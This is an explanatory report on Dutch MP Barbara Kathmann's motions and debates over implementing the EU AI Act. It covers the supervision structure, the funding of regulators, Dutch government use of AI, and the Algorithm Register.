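# Barbara Kathmann on how the Netherlands should implement the EU AI Act

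## Who Barbara Kathmann is and what the AI Act leaves to the Netherlands

Barbara Kathmann is a Dutch politician who has sat in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the directly elected chamber of the Dutch parliament, since 31 March 2021. She entered it for the Labour Party (PvdA) after serving as alderwoman for the economy in Rotterdam, and dealt first with justice and the interior, later with social and economic affairs. She took on digital affairs and privacy after the November 2023 election, which Labour fought on a joint list with the green party GroenLinks. In 2025 she stood 32nd on a list that won only 20 seats, but kept her seat through 29,633 personal votes. A new party, Progressief Nederland (PRO), replaced GroenLinks-PvdA in 2026, and PublicSpaces' conference page *Barbara Kathmann* lists her as its spokesperson on digital affairs. She spoke for PRO in June 2026 when the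 House's digital affairs committee discussed the ministries' accounts for 2025 (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

Since 2024 Kathmann has pressed successive governments over the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets the same rules for every member state, so the Netherlands cannot change them on its own. But it decides who enforces the rules and with how much money, how quickly its own ministries and agencies comply, and what its ministers argue for in Brussels when the EU reopens the law.

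### The rules and the duties of public bodies

The Act sorts AI by the harm it could do to safety, health or fundamental rights, and the requirements get stricter as the risk rises. The cabinet described the categories in a letter to parliament of 20 April 2026 on how it meant to organise supervision, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). The Act bans practices in the top category. Organisations may build and use systems in the next category, high-risk, only under conditions such as risk management and proper handling of data. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as certain machines and medical devices. It can also be high-risk because of its purpose. The Act lists about 30 such uses in eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential public services.

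Lighter transparency rules apply to chatbots and deepfakes, so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, under separate rules. The Act places hardly any obligations on AI outside all these categories, such as spam filters.

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover manipulative AI, the indiscriminate scraping of facial images, and social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and then treats them worse in an unrelated setting. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that whether a system is banned has to be assessed case by case. A ministry therefore has to find out what each of its systems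 does, and cannot just check product names against a list.

For high-risk AI, the Act puts duties on the company that makes a system and on the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. Public bodies carry more of these duties than most businesses. A Dutch municipality that wants to use an AI system to help decide who gets a benefit must first assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. That duty, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, also applies to private organisations providing public services. According to the law firm Steptoe, Article 49 then requires the municipality to register itself and its use of the system in an EU database. If the municipality finds that the system itself is missing from the database, it may not use it.

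That last rule comes from *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site. Once the system is running, the article also requires the municipality to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Where the municipality controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the national supervisor.

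There are exceptions. AI in critical infrastructure goes into a national register and needs no fundamental rights assessment, and the police do not have to disclose sensitive operational data. The Act also lets member states pass stricter laws than its own on searching recorded images for a person's face or other biometric features.

The rules take effect in stages. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the article as the EU first adopted it, gives the original timetable. The bans applied from 2 February 2025. The chapters on supervisors, penalties and general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, so for six months the bans applied without the Act's penalties. Most other rules, including the duties of the municipality in the example, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products a year later. In July 2026 the EU changed part of this timetable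 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The deployers' duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

### What needs a Dutch law

An EU regulation binds people and organisations in the Netherlands without any Dutch statute. The cabinet confirmed in its April 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer that a late national law does not suspend the obligations. A Dutch agency that used a prohibited system in March 2025 was breaking the law.

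The Act cannot by itself give a Dutch inspector the power to inspect an organisation and impose a fine. Each member state must first appoint authorities. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70* requires at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether systems and their users comply. It also requires at least one notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that certify high-risk products. Both must work independently. The state must give them adequate money, technology and staff, including enough permanent personnel who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and it must review those needs every year.

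Article 70 does not specify a budget or number of staff. The Commission receives a report on resources every two years and passes it to a board of member states, which can make recommendations. Each country therefore largely decides in its own budget how much is "adequate", and much of Kathmann's argument with the Dutch government has been about this.

The European Commission reminded member states by letter that they had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, report on staff and money, and notify their rules on penalties. The Dutch cabinet did not open a public consultation on its bill, the Implementation Act, until April 2026. The bill names the supervisors and gives them their powers. The cabinet wrote that it had chosen to design the system carefully and accepted that the law would probably be late. The intended supervisors will not have the formal task or the powers that go with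 it until both chambers pass the bill and it takes effect.

So the rules have no dedicated Dutch enforcer, but existing regulators can act in some cases. The data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) can already act under privacy law when an algorithm handles personal data unlawfully, and the consumer authority can act against algorithms that mislead consumers. Neither power covers everything in the AI Act. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority anywhere had announced any enforcement of them.

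### How a motion works

Kathmann has pursued these points largely through motions, short texts in which the House asks the government to act. Any member can propose one during a debate with the support of four others, according to the House of Representatives of the Netherlands' *The right to propose motions*. That support is procedural, and members frequently vote against motions they have seconded. Many motions on AI come from "two-minute debates", brief plenary sittings after a longer committee debate, in which members have just enough time to read their motions aloud. The House votes on a later day.

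Before the vote, a minister or state secretary gives the government's assessment of the motion. The Tweede Kamer's *Beoordelingskader voor moties* (2024) defines the terms used in these assessments. Martin Bosma, the chair of the House, sent the framework to members in November 2024, and the cabinet was due to start using it on 19 November.

| Assessment | Dutch term | What the minister means by it |
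|---|---|---|
| Left to the House | Oordeel Kamer | No objection, and the motion adds something to existing policy |
| Advised against | Ontraden | An objection to the content, for instance legal, financial or practical |
| Superfluous | Overbodig | The government already does this or has promised it |
| Premature | Ontijdig | The minister asked the member to wait, and the member declined |
| Unacceptable | Onaanvaardbaar | A fundamental objection; adoption could cost the minister or the cabinet its position |

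A minister can also offer to take over a motion, which then passes without a vote unless a member objects. Kathmann tabled some of her motions on AI before the framework, when the Tweede Kamer's older list did not include "premature" or "superfluous". Bosma wrote that ministers had until then also advised against motions for reasons unrelated to their content. "Advised against" in May 2024 is therefore weaker evidence that a minister disagreed with a motion's content than the same words a year later.

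Members normally vote by show of hands, and the chair counts each parliamentary group at its full number of seats, even if some of its members are absent. This is quick, which matters when dozens of motions come up in one sitting, and it reflects how consistently Dutch groups vote together. The record therefore shows which parties were for and against, but seldom how an individual voted. Any member can demand a roll call instead. Since coalition parties tend to back their own ministers, the assessment matters a good deal when the motion comes from an opposition member such as Kathmann.

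An adopted motion is not law. Governments usually do what it asks, but the House can compel them only by withdrawing its confidence, and few members would do that over a register of algorithms. When the House adopts a motion that the cabinet advised against on its content, the cabinet must explain unprompted, and as soon as possible, how it will carry the motion out. Officials at the Interior Ministry prepared such a letter in June 2025, as the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Nota Kamerbrief aangenomen ontraden motie* (2025) records. For any other adopted motion, the member who tabled it has to ask for a reaction through the committee, so these motions can more easily go without follow-up.

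Parliamentary requests to the government can lose force, as two examples from the Tweede Kamer debate *Bescherming persoonsgegevens en digitale grondrechten* on 15 May 2025 show. Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party complained that the government had not carried out an earlier House request to publish its risk-profiling algorithms, and he tabled a motion repeating it. The state secretary called the new motion premature because departments were already working on plans under a different motion.

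In the same debate, Kathmann asked the government in a motion to withhold agreement to changes in European privacy and data law until an independent party had established that they would not weaken privacy rights. The government left the decision on the motion to the House, but only after the responsible state secretary said he read it as a call to prevent an actual erosion of privacy law, a reading that would let the government accept it and change very little. He added that the EU's own data protection supervisor already advises on such changes.

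### The ministers and state secretaries

Several ministries share responsibility for AI, so who answers Kathmann depends on the subject and the year. Zsolt Szabó, state secretary for digitalisation at the Interior Ministry from July 2024 to June 2025, spoke for the government on its own use of algorithms. Teun Struycken, state secretary for legal protection at the Ministry of Justice and Security from July 2024 to August 2025, dealt with privacy law and the AP's budget. Szabó called Van Nispen's motion premature in May 2025, and Struycken gave the narrow reading of Kathmann's motion.

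Vincent Karremans, Minister of Economic Affairs from June 2025 to February 2026, answered Kathmann's questions on 2 September 2025 in the debate printed as the Tweede Kamer's *Formele Telecomraad d.d. 6 juni 2025* (2025). Willemijn Aerdts, State Secretary for the Digital Economy and Digital Sovereignty since 23 February 2026, signed the April 2026 letter on supervision, also on behalf of six colleagues at other ministries.

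Eddie van Marum took over Szabó's brief at the Interior Ministry in 2025, and Eric van der Burg took it over in 2026. As a result, the person who has to carry out a motion is often not the one who assessed it.

### What Kathmann wants

Kathmann wants the AI Act enforced on time, by adequately funded supervisors, and against the state as well as companies. In *Motie van het lid Kathmann* (Kathmann, 2024), dated 11 November 2024, she pointed to the coming ban on unacceptable-risk AI in government and warned that without effective supervision, risky systems could become an integral part of public services. In the May 2025 debate in the Tweede Kamer, she backed Van Nispen's question about protecting the AP's budget from cuts. She also asked for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI, by the first quarter of 2026, several months before the Act required one.

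Kathmann is also concerned about algorithms in the private sector, so it would go too far to say that she wants the rules applied to the state first. Half a year before the November motion, Kathmann (2024), in *Motie beter toezicht op algoritmes in de private sector*, feared that letting organisations in care, education and finance set their own rules would make undesirable effects normal. She also targets large technology companies. The trade magazine Computable quoted her telling the House that Europe must "show our teeth" in enforcing its digital rules.

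Kathmann does not object to simplification as such. Her privacy motion of May 2025 asked the government to reduce bureaucracy and legal uncertainty, provided that the protection stayed intact. By 2 December 2025 the Commission had proposed its Digital Omnibus, and Kathmann and Dassen (2025) argued in *Motie van de leden Kathmann et Dassen* that weaker safeguards would mainly serve American technology giants.

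## Who should supervise AI, and with what money

Kathmann first asked for a new system of supervision on 16 May 2024, before the AI Act had entered into force. Her motion covered private organisations that people depend on heavily in education, care, finance and social services. She wanted the government to find out which algorithms and AI systems these organisations were using, set clear rules for transparent and ethical use, and arrange suitable supervision for each sector. She considered these limits a political choice for the House to make.

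The House rejected the motion on 21 May 2024. The Tweede Kamer's voting record, *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek* (2024), lists six groups in favour: GroenLinks-PvdA, the Socialist Party (SP), the Party for the Animals, DENK, Volt and the social-liberal D66.

### The supervisors' own plan

On the day Kathmann tabled that motion, the Dutch supervisors sent ministers interim advice on how to divide the work under the AI Act. The data protection authority (AP) and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for telecoms networks and other digital infrastructure, led the project. The AP already coordinated the supervision of algorithms, and the RDI chaired a working group of supervisors on AI. The supervisors delivered the final version, AP and RDI's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), on 7 November 2024. They said they wanted to sort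 out the Act's complexity among themselves rather than pass it on to the organisations they supervise.

For AI in products, the AP and RDI proposed that each product stay with the inspectorate that already checks it. For the bans and the listed high-risk uses, they recommended only the AP, the RDI together with the transport inspectorate, the central bank (DNB) and the financial markets authority (AFM). The inspectorates for education, health, justice, and tax and customs would not enforce the Act for these uses, but would help set priorities and report risks they found. The AP and RDI argued that supervision under the Act covers the whole chain from the maker of a system to its user, and that this did not fit the existing role of every sector inspectorate.

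In May, Kathmann had wanted supervision per sector, but of the four sectors in her motion, only finance would get its own supervisors for the listed uses. An education inspector who had doubts about a system that assesses pupils would have to go to the AP. Kathmann's motion also went further than the Act, because it covered all algorithms in those sectors, whatever their risk.

The AP and RDI said that supervisors, including the sector inspectorates in an assisting role, could take on new tasks only if they had enough money and staff. They did not say how much would be needed. For AI in products, they could not yet say how many companies each inspectorate would have to cover, because the older product laws and the AI Act define the companies involved differently. They urged the supervisors to prepare while the government was still writing the Dutch law, because the Act was already in force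 and had fixed deadlines. The government then missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisors.

### The sandbox and the AP's budget

Kathmann returned to supervision on 15 May 2025, eleven weeks before that deadline. In *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Koekkoek*, Kathmann and Koekkoek (2025) asked the government to open a regulatory sandbox by the first quarter of 2026 and to equip the responsible authority well enough to run it. They wanted start-ups, smaller companies and public bodies to be able to use it, so that they would know early on what the law required. The Act already obliged the Netherlands to have a sandbox by August 2026, and the AP and RDI had drafted a design, so the motion mostly asked the government to move faster.

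Szabó, speaking for the cabinet, left the decision on the motion to the House. On 20 May 2025 every group except Forum voor Democratie (FVD) voted for it, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Bescherming persoonsgegevens en digitale grondrechten* (2025).

Funding for the AP had much less support. In the same Tweede Kamer debate, Michiel van Nispen of the SP proposed a motion for a first increase in its budget for 2026. He argued that the budget did not match the AP's existing legal tasks and cited a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy that had recommended a large increase. Struycken advised against the motion because he had no money to cover it. Van Nispen also asked whether Struycken could at least rule out cuts, and Kathmann used the end of her speaking time to support the question. Struycken said he could not, because the cabinet was still working its spring decisions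 into the 2026 budget and the House would hear the result in September.

The House rejected Van Nispen's motion in the same round of votes. Seven groups, including D66, the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the liberal VVD, voted for a sandbox with a well-equipped authority and against more money for the AP. These votes did not strictly contradict each other, because the sandbox motion did not include a sum, and so supporting a "well-equipped" authority committed the groups to little.

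The government missed Kathmann's deadline of the first quarter of 2026. On 20 April 2026, the cabinet wrote to the Tweede Kamer that the supervisors were still going to set up the sandbox, which would cover all sectors. Supervisors would give legal and technical advice to companies developing an AI system, but would not provide computing infrastructure or data and could not suspend any rules. The cabinet mentioned the obligation to have the sandbox ready from August 2026. It is unclear whether it opened on time.

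In a motion of 29 September 2025, *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025) wrote that the government had a blind spot for AI. They asked it to set up a council of independent experts that would advise on opportunities and risks without waiting for a request. The council would have no power to inspect or fine anyone, so it could not replace the missing supervisors. The outcome of the vote is unclear.

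### Ten authorities

That same day in September 2025, the government promised the House that it would report back once it had decided how to supervise AI. On 16 March 2026 the AP urged the new cabinet to speed up, as reported in MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026), and said it was "concerned about the lack of progress in the design of supervision". The AP had an interest in the decision because it stood to receive the largest share of the work.

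The cabinet announced its decision five weeks later, in the April letter to the Tweede Kamer and the draft Implementation Act. It proposed ten market surveillance authorities and wrote that it had largely followed the supervisors' advice.

| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| Data protection authority (AP) | Nearly all the bans, most listed high-risk uses and most transparency duties |
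| Digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) | Radio equipment and part of critical infrastructure |
| Transport and environment inspectorate (ILT) | Pleasure boats, cableways and part of critical infrastructure |
| Financial markets authority (AFM) | Manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people by financial institutions; with DNB, their credit scoring, insurance pricing and transparency |
| Central bank (DNB) | Credit scoring, insurance pricing and transparency at financial institutions, with the AFM |
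| Food and consumer product authority (NVWA) | Toys, gas appliances, and machines and protective equipment for consumers |
| Labour inspectorate (NLA) | Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, and machines and protective equipment for professionals |
| Health and youth care inspectorate (IGJ) | Medical devices |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | High-risk AI in most of the courts |
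| Chair of the Council of State's administrative law division | High-risk AI in that division |

The cabinet wanted organisations to deal with a supervisor they already knew. A maker of medical devices, for example, would still deal with the health inspectorate when its products contained AI. For all areas without an obvious supervisor, the cabinet chose the AP, so that several inspectorates would not each have to build the same expertise. The AP would cover AI in education, employment, access to benefits, policing, migration and elections. Much of this AI is the state's own, and Kathmann had demanded effective supervision of it in November 2024.

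The RDI would be the central contact point and share coordination with the AP. The cabinet wanted to keep AI supervision within the AP separate from privacy supervision and on an equal footing with it. One board member would be responsible for the AI Act, and the AP could take no decision under the Act without that member's consent.

### Objections to the spread

The Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) contains written questions about the plan from five parliamentary groups. The VVD was the most critical of the number of authorities. It complained that the cabinet had explained how it would spread supervision but not why, and it doubted that ten authorities could work efficiently or apply the rules consistently.

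The complaint is only partly fair. By default, the Act assigns regulated products and financial institutions to their existing supervisors, and a country must justify departing from that. Seven of the ten authorities follow from this default. Two more were included because supervision of AI in the courts must not affect judicial independence. The cabinet had a real choice over the remaining uses, and it concentrated that work in the AP.

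The CDA and the right-wing party JA21 asked what happens where the authorities' areas of responsibility meet. JA21 wanted to know who would make the final decision when powers overlap, how supervisors would settle a dispute, and what the AP and RDI could do to enforce coordination. The cabinet did not answer these questions in its letter. It described coordination as shared interpretation, exchange of good practice and joint investigations, all of which depend on the authorities' willingness to cooperate.

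The AP and RDI gave an example of the problem in 2024. The labour inspectorate supervises machines for professional use, and the NVWA supervises food safety. If the AI in a food-processing machine fails and makes the food unsafe, it is not yet clear which of them is responsible. The AP and RDI proposed that the RDI take on cases that cross the boundaries between products and get the legal power to do so.

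Kathmann's group, by then called PRO, supported strong coordination between the supervisors and did not object to their number. In its questions to the state secretary, published by the Tweede Kamer, it asked how they would share staff and knowledge, and how the cabinet would keep them from hesitating over who should act. Most of its criticism was about time and money. It called the late implementation part of a pattern with digital laws. It noted that untargeted scraping of facial images, which the Act bans, was still happening on a large scale, and asked who had the power to stop it. It also thought supervisors could not realistically take on the Act without considerably higher costs.

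Kathmann's 2024 motion suggests that she prefers supervision fitted to each sector, and she is not known to have said that she prefers one lead supervisor to many. The PRO questions are not signed by individual members, so they are only indirect evidence of her views, although she is the group's spokesperson on the subject.

### The motion of November 2026

In its April letter, the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that the new tasks might require extra money, or that supervisors might have to shift priorities within their existing budgets. The ten authorities were still working out what the tasks would cost. D66 asked how the cabinet would weigh the two options, and whether it agreed that existing supervision must not come under pressure. PRO was worried about shifting priorities, because it did not want supervision to get worse in any area. It pointed out that the AP had already said several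 times that it needed more money to do its existing work effectively, and asked the cabinet to promise that none of the AP's tasks would suffer.

Funding also affects when the supervisors get their powers. After the public consultation, the bill had to go back to the council of ministers and then to the Council of State for advice. The cabinet would send it to the House only after finding money for the whole bill. PRO asked whether that meant finding all the extra money the supervisors needed. If it does, any delay in settling the budget also delays enforcement of the Act.

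The subject returned in the debates on the 2027 budget. *Toenemend gemor in Kamer over gebrekkige digitale regie* (Reijner, 2026), an article in the magazine Binnenlands Bestuur, described MPs from left to right asking for more central direction of digital policy, and a cabinet that mostly stayed vague. Sarah El Boujdaini of D66 tabled a first version of a motion on AI supervision as number 13 in the budget file of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, probably on 9 November 2026. The next motion in the file, *Motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* (El Boujdaini, 2026), has that date. It concerns buying a quantum computer, and Kathmann also signed it.

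On 17 November El Boujdaini replaced motion number 13 with a new version, also signed by Zwinkels of the CDA and Kathmann. The Tweede Kamer en Eerste Kamer reported that all three had earlier joined a parliamentary delegation to the European Parliament's AI Days, where the implementation of the AI Act was on the programme. *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* (El Boujdaini, 2026) cites the duty in Article 70(3) of the Act to give supervisors adequate resources. The three members noted that the government had not yet reserved any money from 2028 onwards to equip the authorities for supervising AI and monitoring its impact on fundamental rights. They asked the government to list what the supervision requires and to inform the House in the run-up to the 2027 spring budget memorandum.

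The timing follows the Dutch budget calendar. Struycken explained in 2025 that the cabinet takes its main decisions around the spring memorandum and works them into the next year's budget, which it presents in September. A figure that reaches the House before the spring of 2027 can still influence the 2028 budget, but one that arrives in the autumn is likely to be too late.

The duties for the listed high-risk uses start in December 2027, so the supervisors' workload would grow sharply just as the period without reserved money begins in 2028. Most of the listed uses would fall to the AP.

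The request is modest, since it does not ask for money and the authorities were already working out their costs in April. It adds a deadline and would let the House see the outcome before the cabinet divides up the money. If the phrase about fundamental rights is read literally, the request also covers more than the ten authorities. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, for example, is on the government's list of bodies that protect those rights under the Act, but it would not be a market surveillance authority.

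In May 2025, D66 and the CDA both voted against a first increase in the AP's budget. Eighteen months later, a member of each party signed the motion, which called the supervisors' funding a legal obligation. They may have been willing to sign because it asked only for an inventory. This is some movement towards Kathmann's position, though the inventory does not oblige either party to vote for any funding that follows from it.

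In September 2026 the VVD member Kisteman asked the government about a report that supervisors' staff had grown by 60% in fifteen years. The government corrected its answer in November because it had mixed up the figures for two supervisors, according to 1848.nl's *Herzien antwoord op vragen van het lid Kisteman* (2026). Growth across all supervisors does not show whether the AP can handle the AI Act, but it gives members who are wary of new spending an argument for shifting priorities within existing budgets, which had worried PRO.

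It is unclear why El Boujdaini changed the text, how the government assessed it and whether the House adopted it. The bill's exact status in late 2026 is also unclear. If the cabinet keeps to its own condition and does not find the money before the spring, the House cannot start on the Implementation Act until well into 2027. The Senate would then have to deal with it before the duties for high-risk AI begin that December.

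## How strictly the government's own AI should be treated

On 11 November 2024, less than three months before the AI Act's bans took effect, Kathmann asked the government to find out which AI systems its own organisations were using. Her motion, number 68 in the Interior Ministry's budget file for 2025, noted that public bodies would be barred from using AI with an unacceptable risk from February 2025, and that auditors had just found that the risk level of many government systems was unknown. It follows, though Kathmann did not spell it out, that a ministry cannot show that a system is legal without knowing its risk level.

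Kathmann wanted one classification system for all government AI as soon as possible, with compulsory independent supervision. She also set a "hard deadline" of 1 February 2025 for the Algorithm Register, the public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. From then on, a public body would have to enter an AI system in the register, with its risk class, before using it. Any system that did not comply would have to be switched off until it did.

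### What the auditors found

The figures behind the motion come from *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit. The Rekenkamer asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used or had tried in the past five years, and they listed 433. Of those, 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended, and the status of 5 was unknown. Only 22 of the 433 (5%) were in the Algorithm Register.

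The auditors then looked more closely at the 287 systems in use or being tested. The organisations themselves rated 155 of them as minimal risk, 60 as limited risk and 30 as high risk, and could not classify the other 42. For 54% of the 287 systems, they had made no risk assessment or did not know whether one existed. A third of the high-risk systems had no assessment.

No organisation reported using a banned system. Two systems on the list fell under the bans, but neither was in use. But some organisations said in interviews that they were not sure whether they had any. One worried about buying AI without noticing, because suppliers increasingly build it into ordinary software.

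The motion said the risk level of "many" systems was unknown, and whether that is true depends on which figure is used. About 15% had no risk class, while more than half had no demonstrable assessment. The second figure supports Kathmann better, because a risk class without an assessment behind it is little more than a guess. The auditors did not check any of the answers, and one organisation expected its classes to change once it did the work properly.

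The English summary of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) states that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because fewer requirements then apply. The full report says only, in its chapter on risk, that this "possibly" encourages lower ratings, and it does not identify any organisation that deliberately rated a system too low. Three organisations put their fingerprint-comparison systems in three different risk classes, but that may be legitimate, since the class depends on what an organisation uses a system for.

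### Further than the Act

The motion went beyond the Act. Suppose, for example, that a municipality uses a system trained on old case files to select which benefit recipients to check for fraud.

Under the Act, the municipality must first establish whether the system is banned, which it might be if it amounts to social scoring. Otherwise it is probably high-risk, which means the municipality must carry out the rights assessment and enter the system in the EU database. When Kathmann tabled her motion, those duties were due to start in August 2026, and only for new systems. For high-risk systems that public bodies were already using, the Algemene Rekenkamer gave a deadline of August 2030. If the municipality wrongly rated its system as minimal risk, it would not register it, and nobody might notice the mistake until a supervisor inspected the system.

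Under the motion, the municipality would have had to enter the system in the Dutch register by 1 February 2025, with a risk class that an independent supervisor could check. If it missed the date, it would have had to stop using the system. The same rule would have applied to a spam filter or a program that transcribes interviews, because the motion covered all AI systems, whatever their risk. The Act does not require public bodies to register every AI system.

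Under the government's voluntary approach, the municipality could decide whether to register. Szabó, the state secretary for digitalisation, was working towards registering high-risk AI by the end of 2025, but only at central government organisations. For AI in local government, he pointed to municipal councils and local audit offices as a check.

The motion's breadth also made it hard to carry out. Ministries had registered 22 systems, and after the House voted they would have had only 60 days to register almost everything else or switch it off. The auditors' list included antivirus software. A rule limited to systems that affect decisions about people would have been easier to defend.

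### Szabó's answer

Szabó answered Kathmann's questions on the day she tabled the motion, in the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2024). He said a single classification system already existed because the Act's categories also applied to the government. Kathmann replied that every ministry applied them in its own way and had an incentive to choose a low class, since that meant less hassle. Szabó said he would have to look into whether that incentive existed.

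The auditors' findings support her on the lack of a common method. The Algemene Rekenkamer listed about two dozen instruments that organisations had used to assess risk, from privacy assessments to a business case, and found none that applied across central government. Szabó expected an updated framework for algorithms, including the Act's obligations, by the end of the year.

Kathmann, visibly impatient, told the Tweede Kamer that ministries did not fill in registers or follow guidelines, and that it needed dates so that it would know when to pull the emergency brake. Szabó promised to send them. He agreed that his ministry ran too many workshops and webinars, but announced another working session on AI.

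The meeting ran out of time before ministers could assess the motions, so the formal answer came on 21 November. Szabó (2024), in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, advised against the motion. He repeated that the Act already provided one classification and wrote that organisations were busy applying it. Independent supervision would not be ready by February, he wrote, because careful legislation took time, but he hoped to have it in place before the high-risk requirements started. He added that registrations were speeding up and that he first wanted to continue filling the register together with other public bodies.

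Szabó pointed out that people could challenge a banned practice in the civil courts while there was no supervisor. That protection is weak because a person first has to know that a system played a part in the decision, and 95% of the systems on the auditors' list were not in the public register.

Kathmann had also asked in the debate what power Szabó had to make others stop using illegal systems. In reply to a different motion, he wrote that each ministry is responsible for its own IT, while the Interior Ministry sets frameworks, monitors and encourages. By that description, he could press his colleagues but could not switch off their systems himself.

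The House rejected the motion on 3 December 2024, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Begrotingen BZK, JenV en EZ betreffende digitalisering*. The table shows the seats that the groups in favour won in the November 2023 election.

| Group in favour | Seats |
|---|---|
| GroenLinks-PvdA | 25 |
| D66 | 9 |
| SP | 5 |
| Party for the Animals | 3 |
| DENK | 3 |
| ChristenUnie | 3 |
| Volt | 2 |
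| JA21 | 1 |
| Total | 51 of 150 |

All four coalition parties voted against: the PVV, the VVD, Nieuw Sociaal Contract (NSC) and the farmers' party BBB.

### A motion that nobody opposed

On 20 February 2025, Kathmann tabled a motion with Six Dijkstra of NSC, whose party had just helped to defeat motion 68. It was a reworked version of one they had submitted earlier. They wrote that public bodies were still using algorithms with opaque risk indicators to select people for fraud checks. They asked the government to always tell people when a wholly or partly automated risk selection had led to a decision about them, in a letter that clearly said so and explained how to object or complain. They wanted the government to work this out with the AP and report to the House within three months.

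In the debate, Szabó left the decision on the motion to the House without further comment (Tweede Kamer, *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*). The House adopted it unanimously on 4 March (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, 2025).

This motion was much easier to support than motion 68. It had a co-author from the coalition, and it cited the AP's advice, existing administrative law and the government's own programme. Most importantly, no ministry would have to stop using anything. NSC also had its own grievance, about a Foreign Ministry algorithm that scored visa applicants, which one of its members had raised in the Tweede Kamer in May 2024, in *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek*. Government IT specialists had warned that the algorithm discriminated by nationality and sex, and the ministry had then asked a little-known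 Canadian company for a second opinion.

The agreement did not extend much further. On the same day in March, the Tweede Kamer rejected a motion by Ergin of DENK asking for a list of algorithms whose selections affect people without meaningful human intervention. Szabó had advised against it because the Algorithm Register would provide that information. NSC and GroenLinks-PvdA voted for the motion, but the groups in favour held 73 of the 150 seats.

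If someone lost a benefit after a fraud check, the invented municipality would now have to tell them in the letter that an algorithm had selected them. Someone it checked and cleared might hear nothing, because the motion covers only selections that led to a decision. The motion is broader than motion 68 in another respect, because it applies to algorithms in general, including simple ones that follow rules written by people, which the auditors did not count as AI.

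The government took longer than three months. The Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie's *Kamerbrief motie-Kathmann/Six Dijkstra over burgers altijd informeren als er (deels) geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2025) is dated 14 November 2025, more than eight months after the vote. The cabinet said it had made good progress on transparency but that more was needed. It is unclear how many public bodies now include the notice in their letters.

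### Filling the register without a law

The government promised in July 2023 that the register would be up to date in 2025 and include at least the high-risk algorithms, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Minister en de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025). In February 2025 Ergin told the Tweede Kamer that only 4% of algorithms were registered. Szabó did not dispute the figure and said he wanted to carry on with the existing process and deadlines.

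His case for encouragement drew on some experience with earlier digital rules. In the November 2024 debate in the Tweede Kamer, he noted that public bodies had been legally required to make their websites accessible since 2018, and many still had not done so. He also mentioned the Algorithm Register, and blamed slow compliance with digital rules mainly on a lack of knowledge, skills and capacity, which a legal duty does not supply. Kathmann drew the opposite lesson about the websites, saying there had been enough carrots and it was time for sticks.

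By 15 May 2025, Szabó had told the Tweede Kamer that encouragement was starting to work, even for more sensitive algorithms, and that he would decide around the summer whether a legal duty was needed.

By then, ministries were also working on a request in *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra* (2025), which the House had adopted on 4 March with only the CDA against. The motion asked each ministry for a plan to register algorithms with a large impact on people, on top of high-risk AI, and for a progress report at the end of the year. The replies showed how uneven the register was. The climate ministry and its agencies had nothing in it in June, according to *Brief van de Minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2025). In August, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) counted 19 algorithms at organisations under the economic affairs ministry.

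Interior Ministry officials studied a legal duty to use the Dutch register and recommended against it. They concluded that legislation would slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and require a costly system of supervision. They proposed "compulsory self-regulation" instead. Szabó's successor reported on this to the House on 9 September 2025, in the Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). No general legal duty to use the register is known to have followed.

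The objection about cost has some merit, but it also applies to self-regulation. Compulsory registration of algorithms means little if nobody checks whether public bodies have done it.

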